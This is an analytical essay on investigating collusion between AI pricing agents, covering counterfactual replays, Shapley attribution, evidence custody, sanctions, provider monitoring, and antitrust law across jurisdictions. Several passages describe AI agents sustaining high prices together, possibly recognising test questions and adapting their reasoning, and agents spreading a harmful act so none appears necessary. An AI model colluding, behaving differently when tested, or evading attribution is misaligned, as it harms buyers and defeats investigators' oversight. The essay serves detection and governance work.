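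A governance graph would make such a division easier to supervise. In *Institutional AI*, each log entry carries a digital fingerprint of the published rules, so an inspector can check which version the Controller applied and whether it followed the listed steps. The fingerprint does not prove that the underlying sales data are accurate, so the inspector would have to compare them with A's and B's own records.

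## Applying the rules across firms and countries

A marketplace's data show what sellers A and B charged, but to hold both operators responsible, an investigator has to explain why the price stayed at $20. That takes internal evidence from both firms, which may use different suppliers and operate from different countries.

### Two sensible records

Suppose the investigator starts with A. A's agent noted that B charges $20 and matched the last price cut within a day, so another cut would lose money. Staying at $20 looks like ordinary prudence. B's agent noted the same about A. Only someone who reads both records can see that each seller's caution causes the other's.

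The simulated markets have the same structure. In Garra's experiment, each agent received its own prompt, saw the history of prices and results, and carried forward its own plans, so neither agent's record could contain the other's reasoning.

Reading an agent's reasoning more carefully does not solve this. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a study of pricing agents built on language models, suggests that investigators also test whether prices across the market stay above the competitive level, or ask an agent what it would do if a rival acted differently. Market-wide tests may reveal a problem without identifying the agent behind it. Hypothetical questions need more computing, and may fail if the agent recognises them as a test and adapts its reasoning.

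Complete logs can still fail to show collusion between firms. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the share of an agent's actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain of responsibility, from the user's request to the final step. A and B could both score 100 per cent on this measure, because every price can be traced to an agent and an operator, yet neither firm's chains would include the other firm. According to the paper, investigating joint behaviour requires reconstructing the network of interactions instead.

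### Replaying the market with one agent replaced

The best available method is to test what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. The investigator can extend the rerun of a single agent to both agents, restoring them to their state on a given day and simulating the market from there many times. The investigator then repeats the simulations with A's agent replaced by one that takes profitable price cuts, leaving B's agent free to respond, and again with B's agent replaced instead.

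*MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, uses this kind of replacement. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating harm caused by several agents, removes the agent altogether. Removal makes sense when agents work together on a task, but here it would leave B with a monopoly, which is the same problem as in the but-for test.

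Suppose the replays give these invented results:

| Agents in the replay | Runs in which the price stays high |
|---|---:|
| Both original agents | 95% |
| A's agent replaced | 5% |
| B's agent replaced | 5% |
| Both agents replaced | 0% |

The effect of A's agent is the fall in the probability of a high price when the investigator replaces it:

v(A) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

B's agent has the same effect, so the two add up to 1.80, although replacing both lowers the probability by only 0.95. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes this double counting for the steps of a single agent's work. If a failure needs two faulty steps, each can look fully responsible. Shah's solution is the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. For A it is

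½ × 0.90 + ½ × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.475

B's share is also 0.475, and the two shares add up to the total effect. A court doesn't have to divide damages this way, but given this calculation, at least neither seller can present the other as the sole cause.

The opposite error arises in the earlier case of four sellers, where any three could hold the price up and replacing one agent changes nothing. Sardianos and colleagues propose an index that exposes this:

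ρ = [v(all) − sum of v(each)] / v(all)

If replacing all four agents lowers the probability of a high price by 0.95 and replacing any one has no effect, ρ is 1, meaning the combination produced the harm and no single agent was decisive. For A and B, ρ is about −0.9, because either seller alone could have prevented the high price. Sardianos and colleagues designed the index to detect agents that deliberately spread a harmful act among themselves so that none appears necessary, but sellers in an ordinary market could produce the same figures without planning to.

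A replay can show that A's agent helped keep the price up in the reconstructed market, but not that A agreed to anything, or even that A's agent was punishing price cuts, since replacing a passive agent might also lower the price. The replacement agent must price competitively given A's actual costs, because one that sold below cost would bring down almost any price, including one that was high only because costs were high. The investigator must also estimate how many units buyers would have bought at prices that neither seller charged.

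A finer version of the method could show when an agent's behaviour changed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes ten simulated markets of 300 periods each. The researchers labelled each agent's behaviour in every period as promoting collusion if it raised expected profits and promoting competition if it lowered them. An investigator could look for the week in which A's agent switched from promoting competition to promoting collusion, and then check whether A had changed the agent's instructions or the supplier had updated the model.

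Replays are never perfectly faithful when a supplier hosts the model. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even on their least random setting, so an investigator should report how often a replay matches the original decisions. Computing costs are a smaller worry. If both agents set one price a day for a 90-day quarter, 200 runs of each of the four versions require 144,000 decisions, or $1,440 at one cent each. A replay also needs both firms' records. If it finds no cause, Sardianos and colleagues would report only that none appeared within the limits of the search, and would not treat that as clearing anyone.

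### Sharing records without helping rivals coordinate

A and B could offer to pool their logs so that a shared program could warn them of collusion, but the logs contain trade secrets that would help them coordinate. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) interprets the two American appeals rulings on casino-hotels as depending on whether the software pooled rivals' non-public information. It also reports the European Commission's position that exchanging information can be enough for a case, even without a formal agreement. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the settlement that the Justice Department proposed in September would prohibit Pinnacle, a property manager, from sharing competitively sensitive data with other landlords. A detection program that let A's manager read B's plans could therefore result in illegal collusion.

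A regulator is the safest recipient. It can compel both firms to hand over records and has no reason to pass one firm's plans to the other. But it is slow, may need grounds for suspicion before it can demand anything, and has weaker powers abroad.

A neutral custodian could collect the records continuously and have a replay ready when the regulator asked for one. It would need strict rules against reporting back to the sellers, and someone other than the sellers should appoint it. The replay would also depend on the quality of the records the custodian received. In Sardianos and colleagues' design, recorders outside the agents' control number every entry, so a deletion leaves a visible gap. Before launch, the operator also publishes a statement of what it will record, so a court can distinguish evidence that never existed from evidence that someone lost. A firm that controls its own recorder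 can still invent entries, but it cannot easily make them agree with the other firm's records.

*Secure computation* would let A and B calculate a joint result from encrypted records without either seeing the other's data. For example, they might count the days on which both agents rejected a profitable price cut. This method discloses the least, but it cannot verify that the inputs are true, and someone has to choose the question in advance. Only the regulator should receive the result. Otherwise, A would learn from a weekly report that neither agent planned to cut its price that B was holding to $20, which would make the collusion more stable.

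Secure computation is therefore better for routine screening than for proving a case. For a full investigation, a custodian that answers to the regulator seems the best compromise, at least where sellers trade enough to justify its cost.

### When a sanctioned agent comes back

Suppose the evidence is good enough for the marketplace to suspend A's agent. Idowu and colleagues describe how a developer could replace a sanctioned "Model A" with "Model A.1", whose parameters differ by 1 per cent, and start again with a clean reputation. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. A threshold based on the share of parameters changed would work badly, because an honest update could alter many parameters, while a one-line change to the instructions alters none.

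Escalating penalties are especially easy to evade if they attach to agents rather than firms. Under the governance graph in *Institutional AI*, a firm receives a warning before its first fine. If the warning applied only to the agent, the firm could deploy a fresh copy after each warning and never pay a fine.

A sanction tied to the operator still applies after the agent is redeployed, and it falls on the party that keeps the profit. But A's owners can avoid it by opening a new company and a new seller account. The marketplace could link accounts that share owners, bank details or stock, and require a deposit from new sellers. A refundable deposit of $0.5M would make abandoning a company expensive. At 10 per cent interest, it would also cost an honest newcomer $50,000 a year, a sixth of the $300,000 that seller C expected to earn. A smaller deposit that grew with sales would deter fewer newcomers.

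Sanctions tied to an agent are still useful when the fault lies in the product. If 1,000 sellers use an agent that never undercuts a copy of itself, restricting that product corrects the problem faster than bringing 1,000 separate cases. An examiner could check whether a new agent is a disguised copy of a restricted one by running both in the same test markets and comparing what they do. Unrelated products that share a model may also behave alike, so a match should lead to a new test rather than automatic suspension.

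### What a shared model provider can see

If A's and B's agents run on the same hosted model, the model's provider may process both sellers' instructions and price histories. The provider could look for messages in which its model proposes a price to a competitor, or for customers whose agents repeatedly reject profitable price cuts. But it may not know the sellers' costs, and if both sellers reach the model through one developer's service, it may see a single business customer instead of two competing sellers.

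The provider also owes duties to each customer under its contracts. If it warned customer A that customer B's agent was refusing to cut prices, it would breach B's confidence and give a competitor useful information. It could safely block a message that proposed a common price, correct the model for all customers, or report to an authority if its terms allowed this. Testing the model in simulated markets would avoid using customers' data, so it is a better starting point than reading their traffic.

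Suarez, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI: Future Issues*, describe how a provider could become involved in collusion without any customer intending it. In their example, five manufacturers each ask the same AI agent for the most profitable price, and the agent uses all five firms' data to answer. Under the British cases they describe, a firm that did not know an intermediary would pass on its information has a defence, but the intermediary and the recipient can still be liable. They also warn that EU authorities might presume that a firm that aggregates competitors' data knew the data was being used illegally.

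Rules that make liability depend on what a provider knew discourage providers from monitoring their customers, because a provider that monitors may find evidence it then has to act on, while one that doesn't can say it did not know. Presuming knowledge removes this advantage, but it would be harsh on the supplier of a general model that handles millions of unrelated requests. A duty to test, with some protection for providers that promptly report what they find, would give them a better reason to look.

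Contracts can help only with the problem of pooled data. Mayer Brown advises firms to have vendors certify that they keep each client's data separate, and to restrict what vendors may share.

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses, and it can undo a penalty's effect just as full insurance can. If the provider has promised to cover the $2.0M sanction that would cancel A's gain at 20 per cent detection, A keeps the gain and expects to pay nothing. The provider could charge A for the risk, but if it cannot tell risky customers from safe ones and spreads the expected cost of $0.4M over 1,000 customers, A pays only $400. If A instead indemnified the provider, the provider would have less reason to test its model. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, particularly for fines. A more sensible indemnity would exclude A's gain from collusion, cover only faults that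 A could not have detected, and lapse if A ignored warning signs.

### Small operators and open models

A small seller can rely on a supplier or marketplace to keep the records needed for a replay, unless the seller wrote its own agent and trades on its own website.

An operator can also download an openly released model and run it on its own computers. No provider can then block a message, preserve an old version or report a pattern across customers. The replay may be more accurate, however. Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, repeats its decisions exactly. The investigator can obtain the same public model, but still needs A's instructions, memory and any changes A made to the parameters. A licence or marketplace rule could require sellers to keep these records.

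### One deployment in five legal systems

Now suppose A is based in Singapore and B in India, and both sell through an American marketplace to buyers in the United States, the EU, the UK, India and Singapore. Competition law in all five places can apply to foreign firms whose conduct affects the local market. The table compares the rules the two sellers would face.

| Place | What the main cartel rule requires | When A answers for its agent | If the agents only watch public prices |
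|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An agreement | No settled general rule; California bars blaming the AI's autonomy | Usually lawful |
| EU | An agreement or concerted practice | When the agent works under A's direction or control | Usually lawful |
| UK | An agreement or concerted practice | Much as in the EU | Usually lawful, but a market investigation can impose remedies |
| India | An agreement, which includes acting in concert | The authority looks to the firm that benefits economically | Unsettled |
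| Singapore | An agreement or concerted practice | When the harm was foreseeable | Unsettled |

The Indian and Singaporean entries on agents are based on the authorities' announcements, and courts there may disagree. Enforcement is also developing at different speeds. According to Mayer Brown, at least 12 American states have brought actions or passed laws on algorithmic pricing, and a senior Commission official described a "large-scale exercise" on pricing algorithms in March 2026.

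If A's and B's agents had only watched each other's prices, the British authority could order a change to the marketplace's British site while the American site stayed as it was. The agents might then compete in London and keep the price at $20 in Chicago.

If A's agent had proposed the price and B's had accepted, all five authorities could open cases. Immunity in one country does not bind the others, so A's lawyers would have to seek leniency from each authority separately, preferably on the same day. The damages buyers could claim would depend on where they live. If half of the $1.0M quarterly overcharge fell on Americans, trebling would raise their claims to $1.5M, and buyers elsewhere could claim $0.5M, for a total of $2.0M. The total would be $3.0M if every buyer were American and $1.0M if none were.

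Even a good replay might carry different weight as evidence in different countries. Sardianos and colleagues note that American federal courts consider a method's error rate, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, while the relevant EU rules leave admissibility to each country's procedural law. An investigator who expects to share evidence should measure the replay's errors from the start and keep a version that other authorities can run.

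Collecting a penalty is harder still if A has no assets in the country that imposes it. The marketplace offers some leverage because it holds sellers' money before paying them. A turns over $40M a year, $6M of it in the UK, so a marketplace that pays sellers every two weeks holds about $0.23M of A's British revenue at a time. That would help secure a small fine but not a $2.0M sanction. The marketplace could also exclude A until A paid the penalty, although A might move to a site with looser checks.

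*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) suggests borrowing from shipping, where vessels broadcast their identity and position and treaties set out duties of cooperation. It proposes unique identifiers for AI systems, registries and central incident reporting, with the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a possible foundation. An identifier that worked in all five places would save each authority from finding out separately who operated A's agent. The analogy is weaker for enforcement, because a port can detain a ship, but a copy of A's agent can run anywhere. An agreement to preserve logs at another authority's request would be more modest than a treaty on agents, and more useful in this case.

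### When firms write the rules together

Model providers and developers could avoid some of these differences by adopting common standards against collusion, such as one log format and a shared set of test markets. But competitors that agree on how their products will behave need to consider whether the agreement itself complies with competition law. A 2026 dispute over cooperation on AI safety illustrates the difficulties.

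In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to jointly slow the development of their most advanced models, and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Six days later, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down, which remains unproven. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to competitors agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing its own work for safety.

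The case for special protection is that legal uncertainty can deter useful cooperation. American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into replacements in February 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The revision was still in progress in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* argues that an existing statute on joint research only partly protects agreements on the pace of development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that two senators proposed an exemption limited to sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust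 exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes the effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence legislation.

Opponents suspect that large companies would use an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competition. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of firms that seek both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned firms writing the rules under an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief said the company did not need an exemption for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

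Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the authorities. One warned against ever letting safety benefits offset harm to competition, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers unsuccessfully defended a ban on competitive bidding as necessary for public safety. Another said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

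A 2014 policy statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats, which it distinguished from prices, costs, output and strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful precedent for reports of incidents and model weaknesses, but a poor fit for agreements on release dates or the pace of development.

Most of an anti-collusion standard would fall on the safer side of that line. Developers can share a log format, a set of artificial test markets and a description of how an agent failed without revealing a customer's prices. A rule that every agent must wait a day before answering a price cut is riskier because competitors would be agreeing on how their customers' prices respond, even if the rule is meant to make undercutting profitable. A marketplace or public authority should decide on such a rule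 after hearing from buyers and smaller developers. Requiring expensive tests would raise Ferguson's concern in another form, since large developers could afford them more easily than their challengers.

Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would not stop state authorities or private claimants from suing, and authorities abroad could disagree. A general safe harbour based on market share might not help the main model providers. The International Center for Law & Economics has recommended a threshold of 25 per cent of the market for joint research, according to aicentral. The providers of the three model families behind nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* would probably exceed that together.

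An exemption would protect firms better than a letter, but it is harder to justify here than for a coordinated slowdown. A slowdown requires competitors to limit their output, whereas developers can share most of what they need to detect collusion without restricting what anyone sells.
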